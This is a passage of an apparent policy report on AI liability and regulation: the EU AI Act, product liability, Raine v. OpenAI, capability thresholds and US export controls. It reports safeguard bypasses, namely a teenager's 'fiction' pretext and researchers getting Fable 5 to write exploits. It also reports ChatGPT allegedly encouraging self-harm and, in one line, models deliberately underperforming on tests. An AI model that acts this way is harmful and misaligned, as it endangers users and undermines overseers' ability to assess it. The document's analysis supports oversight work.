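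In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. Without that information, outsiders cannot easily work out which document should have changed after an incident.

By November the Commission was asking more specific questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. These questions come close to asking whether the companies have updated their Model Reports. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Code already gives less readable model reasoning as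 an example of what belongs in a Model Report.

As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have publicly found any Model Report out of date. To do so, it would need evidence from outside the report. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results. That capacity would help the AI Office most when a developer says an old report needs no update because the model has not changed.

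## Does a declared limit protect the developer from liability?

A declared limit often gives a developer little protection when someone hurt by its product sues, which can happen even if the developer has satisfied every regulator. Courts mostly ask what the developer could have foreseen and prevented, and a written ban on a use shows that the developer foresaw it.

### Foreseeable use in American law

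Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. The *First Amended Complaint* (2025) in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case about a teenager's suicide, gives the state's two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when "used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable manner". It fails the second if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Failing either test makes the design defective, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Makers also have a duty to warn of dangers they knew or could have known about.

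A good warning can defeat a claim that the maker failed to warn, but the design may still be defective. Suppose a plant identification app's terms limit it to garden plants, but it labels some poisonous wild berries as edible when a walker uses it to forage. If the company could cheaply have blocked the app from identifying wild berries, a court might find the design defective however clear the terms were. The warning would protect the company much more if no practical change would have helped.

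Developers can also argue that a chatbot isn't a product at all. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes two cases in which the courts asked whether particular features worked like the safeguards, warnings and defaults that product law already covers, and so avoided that general question. Even a developer that wins may first have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments, which could show that it knew about a capability its public documents never mentioned.

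### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a cutoff corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Member states must put its rules into national law.

Under the directive, manufacturers are liable without fault for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. Software counts as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Discrimination alone isn't grounds for a claim, so an applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment tool would need to rely on another law.

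Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the text prepared for signature, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", and the court must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. In the recitals, which explain the directive's articles, this use covers the manufacturer's intended use, the ordinary use of a product with that design, and uses that result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", including mistakes by people who aren't concentrating and the predictable behaviour of children. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and Article 15 prevents a manufacturer from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract. An exclusion in the terms of service might therefore help to keep an assistant out of the AI Act's high-risk category but give the developer no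 protection against a claim by an injured user.

The word "lawful" helps developers somewhat, because a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers is acting unlawfully, even though every frontier developer expects such attempts. But recitals only guide interpretation, and a court could still decide that weak safeguards made the product defective.

The directive also covers products that change after sale. The court must consider the effect of a product's ability to learn or acquire new features. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses that defence if the cause is software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

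A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but this defence fails if the defect became discoverable while the manufacturer still controlled the product. Suppose a developer releases an assistant in January, and in March outside testers find that an ordinary way of phrasing a question makes it recommend dangerous doses of a common painkiller. If a user follows such advice in June, the developer can't rely on what people knew in January. Liability law may therefore give the developer a reason to act on an unchanged model, for which California's SB 53 requires no new report.

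Developers could still argue that a chatbot's bad advice is only information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product, giving the contents of an e-book as an example. The injured user would reply that the software composed the advice, and that under another recital a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The user seems to have the better argument, but the courts will have to decide.

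A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the manufacturer's control, then puts it on the market, becomes a manufacturer. If product safety law sets no threshold for "substantial", the directive requires a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the original risk assessment did not foresee. The change must also create a hazard, change the nature of a hazard or increase the risk. Including performance matters for general assistants, which can become far more capable while their stated purpose stays the same. When the original manufacturer makes such a change through an update, the product counts as newly released. A chatbot launched in 2024 could therefore come under the new rules after a substantial update in 2027.

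A declared limit can help a developer that only supplies the model. If another company builds a defective medical app on the model, the developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design. A clear statement that the model was unsuitable for medical use would be good evidence of that.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and later began confiding in it. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family.

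In their design claim, the parents allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT once refused outright to discuss self-harm, but OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation". (The complaint gives two dates for the end of the refusal rule, May 2024 and February 2025.) The parents argue that a safer design was available, because ChatGPT still refused some requests that would infringe copyright. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

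OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the filing's list of possible causes, which includes "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI pointed to terms that require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also cited a clause limiting its liability.

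The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025). The family alleges in its complaint that his use was reasonably foreseeable.

On the design claim, calling the use "unintended" or "unauthorised" doesn't help OpenAI much, because California's test also covers foreseeable uses. Calling it "unforeseeable" would help, but that is hard to believe when OpenAI had a rule against this use, software to detect it and instructions for how the model should respond. The argument about bypassed safeguards is somewhat better. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, a commentary on the case, points out that, by the complaint's own account, Adam often got past the safeguards by saying he was writing fiction. But that excuse takes no technical skill, and a developer could expect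 a teenager to try it.

OpenAI's best defence is about causation and doesn't depend on its terms. The company says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A jury could conclude that ChatGPT responded badly and still doubt that it caused his death.

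No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence. In February 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. By August the cases were assigned to Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). As of early December, the cases do not seem to have a trial date.

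### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida's attorney general had already sued the company in June, partly under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states say OpenAI made such claims to parents and also presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". By contrast, they say, people who relied on ChatGPT got responses that included dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence or suicide. The states also use the app's age ratings, 12+ and 13+, as evidence, because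 an age rating is a statement to parents about who a product is for. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

OpenAI uses its declared limits as a defence in *Raine*, while the states use its public descriptions against it. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was suitable for teenagers, a ban on self-harm in its terms doesn't make that statement true. The states will still have to show that specific claims were misleading. A court may regard "trustworthy and reliable" as ordinary advertising, but a claim that a particular safeguard works is easier to test.

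The suits also cover uses that OpenAI added later. Citing OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face incident, the states raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A description that was fair for a chatbot could mislead buyers once the same product can act on their behalf.

### Who can enforce a usage policy?

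A developer can enforce its usage policy against a customer by refusing requests, closing accounts or suing. Other people normally can't enforce the policy, even when a rule in it exists to protect them, and they aren't bound by it. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A clause in the gunman's contract limiting OpenAI's liability would be a weak defence against a claim by someone who never agreed to it.

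An outsider can sometimes get a court to impose a restriction that the policy can't. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and a California judge ordered it to keep the account locked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The judge could make that order because OpenAI runs the service. The order covered only that account and would not have stopped the man from using another company's chatbot.

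A developer running a hosted service can scan messages for signs of prohibited use, add a filter the same day and cut off a customer. The 377 flagged messages in *Raine* show the legal risk this creates. A company that can detect a prohibited use will find it hard to argue later that it couldn't have known about it or stopped it. Monitoring less closely may not protect the company, because courts also consider what it could have foreseen.

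A developer that publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with Whisper, loses most of these powers. It can't withdraw the copies or make anyone install a safer version. If someone breaks a use restriction in the licence, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and go to court.

A developer that publishes its model's weights may lose some liability. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that can no longer update a product has given up control of it, and can therefore argue that a defect arose after release. The directive also doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such a model into a commercial product, the company can be liable for the model's defects, but the model's developer is not. This is reasonable for volunteers, but it means that the developers least able to enforce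 a declared limit also have the weakest legal reason to try. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services might not qualify for the exemption, since a court could regard that as commercial activity.

### When the customer rejects the limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, but they later failed to agree on how the department could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

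The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers.

The courts reached opposite results on the two designations. In August 2026, a federal judge in Northern California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to consider it a national security risk to keep building Claude into its systems.

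The restrictions based on that second designation therefore stayed in place. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. No later ruling appears to have been reported by early December. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise defence contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

The designation doesn't require Anthropic to remove Claude's limits, so the company can keep them if it accepts the loss of business. That loss could extend well beyond the original contract if contractors follow the lawyers' advice. A smaller developer, or one that depended on a single customer, might have dropped its limits.

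"All lawful purposes" is also a declared use, and nearly as broad as "general assistance". It would leave the department to decide, at least at first, whether a new use was lawful. The permitted uses would also grow whenever the law became more permissive or the model learned to do something new. Anthropic's two exclusions would have stayed the same, but they would have been hard to enforce if the company couldn't see what the military was doing with the model.

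## Should rules follow capability instead of intended use?

A legislature can base legal duties on what a model can do, regardless of what its developer says it is for. The EU's AI Act now bases some rules on capability and others on intended purpose. It started with intended purpose alone, and negotiators argued about general-purpose AI until the final round of talks.

### How the AI Act came to use both

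According to the European Parliament's timeline, the European Commission's 2021 proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks. The classification depended mostly on intended purpose, which left no obvious place for a language model. A developer could truthfully say it had no particular use in mind for its model, and the heaviest duties would begin only when another company turned the model into something like a recruitment tool.

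The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, first tried to fix this without abandoning intended purpose. Its December 2022 position would have applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use for high-risk purposes, unless the provider excluded all such uses in the accompanying information. The provider had to make that exclusion in good faith, and it would not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier, and a company with millions of users nearly always has reason to expect some misuse, so the exception might have been of little use. Lawmakers later dropped the clause, though paragraph 12 of the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines revives part of the idea.

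In June 2023, Parliament proposed duties for developers of "foundation models" (roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models), whatever people used the models for. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, arguing that the EU should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, and leave the models to codes of conduct and model cards. The compromise reached in December 2023 became law in 2024. It requires documentation for most general-purpose models and imposes safety duties only on developers of the most capable ones.

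*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) defends this division on the grounds that developers and deployers control different things. The developer controls the training data and built-in safeguards, and can foresee general risks such as the writing of malware. The deployer controls who uses the system, for which tasks, and whether a person checks the result.

### Articles 51 and 52

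Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve. Since nobody has an agreed way to measure this directly, the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations in total. By the approximation of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach that figure after about 17 trillion tokens:

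6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25

Intended use doesn't enter the calculation, and a developer can work out the answer before training starts.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, for example because the model is much less capable than its training computation suggests. A provider gains little by arguing just to win time, because the Commission says that if it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

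The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include benchmark results, the tools the model can use and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. Even the capability rules therefore depend partly on how widely a model is used, though the annex's criteria don't cover what its users do with it.

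Designation matters because some techniques can improve a model with little extra training. If one of them has the same effect as a fivefold increase in training, a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 2 × 10^25. That is twice the threshold, but the presumption doesn't apply, so the Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

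The leading developers also write capability rules for themselves, in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. A developer picks a few severe harms, such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and for each describes a level of model ability that would make it considerably more likely. The developer then tests new models against these levels. If a model reaches one, or the tests can't rule that out, the developer is supposed to have matching safeguards in place before release.

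Anthropic applied a capability threshold to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, when it treated the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons and released it with safeguards against such requests. Anthropic could decide this without knowing the model's intended use, because the threshold concerns people it doesn't want as customers.

Developers write these frameworks themselves, a weakness the frameworks share with declarations of intended use. The developer chooses which harms to cover and where to set the thresholds, usually runs the decisive tests, and can revise the framework later. California and the EU's Code of Practice require large developers to have a framework and follow it, but let them set most of the thresholds.

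### The arguments on each side

Supporters of capability rules argue that some harms don't depend on a model's declared use. A model that can break into a bank's network is just as useful to a thief whether its developer sells it for coding or for writing poetry. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, so a rule based on intended purpose would not have covered the model until somebody marketed it for hacking.

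Anthropic supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed basing such decisions on third-party assessments. A commentary in Just Security calls government capability tests worthwhile but argues that they should be mandatory, because a voluntary scheme can't bind a developer that doesn't want to take part.

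The best objection to basing rules on capability is that a model's abilities don't endanger anyone until people can use them. Claude Fable 5's classifiers, for example, keep the public from using most of the underlying model's hacking ability. This is a good reason to test finished products as well as models, but a weaker reason to ignore the models, since someone who steals the parameters or defeats the classifiers gets the full ability.

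Supporters of capability rules also point out that a company can word a declaration to avoid duties. The Business Software Alliance's July proposal to the Commission would make this easy. Opponents can answer that companies can avoid capability rules too, by stopping just short of 10^25 operations or choosing undemanding tests. But capability rules have a clear advantage here, because an outsider can repeat a test, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with its own cyber range for GPT-6 Astra, whereas nobody outside a company can measure what it intended.

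France, Germany and Italy argued for use-based rules in 2023, and the Business Software Alliance does so now. The argument is that most harms depend on the setting. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to summarise claimants' files, and a summary leaves out a disability. If a student uses the same model to revise for an exam, a similar omission might lose them a mark or two. A test of summarising ability wouldn't distinguish the two cases, and only the office knows that it has halved the time its staff spend checking summaries. This argument seems right for the harms it describes, and the high-risk rules exist for that reason. It works much less well for a cyberattack, because the attacker controls the setting.

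Capability tests are also uncertain. GPT-5.5, for example, reliably solved one more long hacking task when testers lifted a limit on tokens. Vinh Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes defining which models to cover as the hardest part of the American scheme in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. A defender of capability rules can reply that a law doesn't need an exact measurement, because it can set a cautious presumption and let the developer rebut it, as Article 52 does.

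Caution has a price, though, and people with harmless purposes pay part of it. The cautious classifiers that Anthropic put on Fable 5 can block a programmer who is looking for bugs in her own code. Anthropic also required that it keep customers' data for 30 days, so that it could investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards. Kristian Stout, in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, adds a worry about competition: even a voluntary review could become a gate that favours established companies. (ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, is a research organisation.)

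One reply is that a few blocked requests do little harm compared with a successful attack on a power grid. Another is that the AI Act's model duties fall on the few companies that develop the most capable models, so a bakery that uses such a model to write its newsletter has none of these duties. This second point answers the objection about paperwork better than the one about blocked requests, because blocked requests affect every customer.

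### The American order of June 2026

The United States tried a capability rule in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that instructs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order applies regardless of what the developer says the model is for, and it expressly states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

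Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

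The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic called it a narrow bypass that exposed minor flaws.

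Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Anthropic produced these results during a dispute about its own product. But if they are right, the government withdrew two models over an ability that many others had, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control those others. A capability rule with a published threshold would have had to treat all these models alike.

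### Did declared use play any part?

Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. The Commerce Department placed controls on both, so the developer's declared use seems to have played no direct part in its decision.

One of the letter's legal grounds does mention use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter relied on a power over emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports at risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. An essay in the Harvard Law Review finds the choice of the diversion rule odd. In any case, that rule concerns what a foreign intelligence service might do with the model, and Anthropic's own statement of purpose would not address that.

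When the government relaxed the controls, it gave more weight to who would use the models and whether the safeguards worked. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, having decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He kept the right to change the list of partners at any time (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Capability alone does not explain why Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, for users the government had approved.

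### Licensing in practice

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June, it gave only a small group of partners access to the model, saying the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that no single measure amounts to licensing, but that a company that has watched the government withdraw a competitor's models will not treat the next request as voluntary. The Center for American Progress often criticizes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as creating preapproval in practice.

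The description fits the events of June well, because the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement. It fits the later framework less exactly, since a developer can still legally decline to take part. Industry executives nevertheless consider it risky to skip the review, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026).

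The administration completed that framework in early August but has not published it. Ramkumar's sources say it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models. That exemption is hard to defend on grounds of capability, because an open-weight model with the same abilities is at least as useful to an attacker, and its developer can't withdraw it if it proves dangerous. The government may have other reasons, such as wanting American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

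A secret threshold also prevents developers from knowing whether they have crossed it and the public from knowing whether the government applies it evenly. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and adding a public screen based on computation or capability. The EU's 10^25 presumption already works much like this. A public screen would tell developers in advance that the government expected to review their models, though it would not have prevented the argument over Fable 5, which was about how well the safeguards worked.

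### Using both

Rules can follow both capability and intended use, as they do in the EU. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a model with systemic risk, the EU requires two assessments, and neither could replace the other. The model's developer has to assess risks such as hacking, and the tool's provider has to check how well the tool ranks applicants.

Capability rules alone would miss many ordinary harms. Whisper was trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, and no hacking or weapons test would have flagged it, but it could still put invented sentences into a patient's record. If rules were based only on intended use, they would miss a general model that is sold for office work but can also attack a hospital's network. Both kinds of rules can miss a small model that someone has trained specifically to hack.

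Using both kinds of rules also requires companies to share information. Suppose a developer finds that its new model is much better at persuading people. That matters little in a tool that checks spreadsheets but a great deal in an app that lonely teenagers talk to every night. The developer may not know about the app, and the app's maker, who knows its users, may never have seen the test results.

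## How can a stale declaration be detected and revised?

Evidence that a declaration is out of date is usually scattered. The developer has test results and perhaps usage logs, its business customers know their own users, and a hospital or the police may be the first to learn that something has gone wrong.

### Where the evidence comes from

A developer can repeat its capability tests after release. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to run lighter tests throughout a model's life at points they choose in advance, such as after a set period or when the model gets new tools. Keeping two series of results would help. The first always uses the original setup, so a higher score means that the model has changed. The second uses the best tools and prompts anyone has found by the time of the test. If the first score stays at 30% while the second rises to 50%,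 a declaration based on the first score is out of date even though the model hasn't changed.

Tests cover only the abilities that someone thought to measure, and they provide no information about customers. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, which the Code lists as a form of deception.

Usage logs show what people ask for, including uses no tester anticipated, but they often lack context. A request to sort 40 names by urgency could come from a plumber or an emergency ward. The company that built the ward's software knows what the list is for, but it may not know that the developer never tested the model for triage. If it does, it has little reason to say so.

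Incident reports usually come only after someone has been harmed. They also miss errors that nobody traces to the model. If Whisper adds an invented sentence to a medical note and a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because of it, the hospital may record only a prescribing error.

Outside assessors can look for what the developer has missed. The Code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. A developer can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. An assessor who works inside the company, with access like an employee's, could also read usage logs and failed tests, and so learn whether staff already knew a declaration was wrong. But the developer grants that access and may be able to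 limit what the assessor sees or publishes. Neither kind of assessor will find a use that leaves no trace in the developer's records.

### What people use chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own users, covers the consumer product from its launch to July 2025. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the researchers drew 1.58 million messages at random from more than 1.1 million conversations, all by logged-in adults with consumer accounts. GPT-5 sorted the messages by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages for context. The researchers checked its classifications against human judgements on another set of conversations.

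The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in mid-2025. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from existing users, so a developer can't assume that they will keep doing what they did at first.

Over about the same year, writing fell from 34% to 24% of messages, and technical help, which includes programming, fell from nearly 12% to 5%. A declaration of "writing and technical help" would therefore have covered about 46% of messages at the start and 29% at the end.

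Developers' statements emphasise different uses. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra for "complex work", and Google recommends Gemini 3.1 Pro for advanced coding. In the study, programming made up 4.2% of messages, and tutoring and teaching 10.2%. OpenAI's summary of the results, *How people are using ChatGPT*, calls coding a niche activity. The comparison is rough, because both models are newer than the study, and the study left out business accounts and specialised tools, which programmers often use. Even so, neither statement would lead a reader to expect so much teaching.

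The figures on health are harder to interpret. Chatterji and colleagues group health with fitness, beauty and self-care, and include that category in "practical guidance", which accounts for 28.3% of messages. Without tutoring, the rest of practical guidance is about 18% of messages, which covers the health category, how-to advice and creative ideas together. OpenAI's more recent figure, 230 million people asking about health and wellness every week, counts people instead of messages, so it includes someone who asks about a headache once and about spreadsheets fifty times. Neither figure shows how many people ask for a diagnosis.

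The study also excluded users under 18, so it could not have shown how teenagers like Adam Raine were using ChatGPT.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, matches conversations to the tasks that make up people's jobs. One report found that users were increasingly handing over whole tasks. Around the same time, OpenAI's researchers found the opposite trend, with a growing share of messages asking ChatGPT for information or advice and a falling share asking it to produce something. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic left out conversations it couldn't match to a job task. The index is still useful for checking a declaration about office work, but this omission makes it less useful for discovering that people have started to confide in a model.

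### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code sets these deadlines for a developer's first report to the AI Office:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

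The deadline for the first report is ten days after the developer learns that its model was involved. If a patient dies in March and the developer hears about the model's role in June, the ten days start in June. The first report covers what happened and what the developer intends to do, and an analysis of the cause can follow. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

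California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include, for example, theft of a model's parameters that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The death of one patient after bad medical advice would probably not count.

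The Code sets much firmer deadlines for reporting incidents than for revising documents afterwards. A developer should tell the AI Office within two days if its model has disrupted a power grid, but it then only has to update its Model Report within a "reasonable" time.

### How EU chemicals law handles new uses

Chemical suppliers, like AI developers, sell general-purpose products to customers who find new uses for them. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies to register substances and list the uses they have identified. For many hazardous substances, they must also describe the conditions for safe use.

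*Title V Downstream Users* (2011) reproduces Articles 37 to 39, which give business customers rights and duties as well. A customer can write to its supplier about a new use and ask for it to become an identified use. The supplier must assess it before the next delivery or within a month, whichever is later. If the supplier can't support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must explain why to the customer and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

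A customer that uses a chemical outside the supplier's conditions, or in a way the supplier advises against, must make its own safety assessment. Exceptions include uses of less than one tonne a year. The customer must also report the use to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before starting or continuing it. When a supplier passes on a registration number for the chemical, the customer has six months to report and twelve to complete the assessment. ECHA receives only a short description of the use, because the customer can keep the full assessment, according to HSA's *Downstream Users*, a guide from Ireland's chemicals regulator.

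An AI law could borrow this approach. A company that wanted to use a general model for sorting patients would have to ask the developer to test it for that purpose, or test it itself and tell a regulator. The developer would learn about many new uses without reading anyone's conversations, and a customer that wanted to keep its use secret from the developer could do its own testing. An exemption for individuals and low-stakes uses could serve the same purpose as the one-tonne limit.

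REACH also shows that such a duty can produce few reports. ECHA's *Overview on downstream user reports* counts 1,132 reports from 422 companies and other organisations between May 2011 and December 2018, or about 150 a year for the whole EU. This may mean that suppliers had already covered most uses, or that many customers never reported theirs. The most common reason for reporting, given 1,076 times, was that the customer had told the supplier about the use and the supplier still hadn't covered it. Uses that the supplier advised against were reported only 32 times. A reporting duty may therefore be least likely to reveal the uses that most worry suppliers.

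Suppliers have not been much better at updating their own declarations. REACH originally required them to update a registration "without undue delay" when they had new information. According to slides published by Austria's chamber of commerce (WKO, 2019), suppliers had never updated 67% of registrations and 45% of those more than four years old. Some of the registrations they never updated may still have been accurate.

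Part of the problem was that many companies had registered substances jointly. Companies told the consultancy Amec Foster Wheeler (2017) that it was unclear who was responsible for updates, and that the groups could disband after registration. Responsibility for updating a declaration could easily become just as unclear when several companies have modified an open-weight model in turn.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1435* (2020) gives chemical suppliers three months to add a new use once they have the information to assess it, six months to report new knowledge of risks, and twelve months to revise a safety report. It treats information as new if the supplier has learned of it, or could reasonably have been expected to, since the last update, even if the information existed before. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from arguing that a newly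 discovered ability doesn't count because the model always had it, and would weaken the incentive to avoid looking for such abilities.

In April 2025, the Commission presented plans to make registrations expire after ten years, as JD Supra's *REACHing For Resilience* reports. A year later, it abandoned the whole revision of REACH, saying companies needed legal certainty, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

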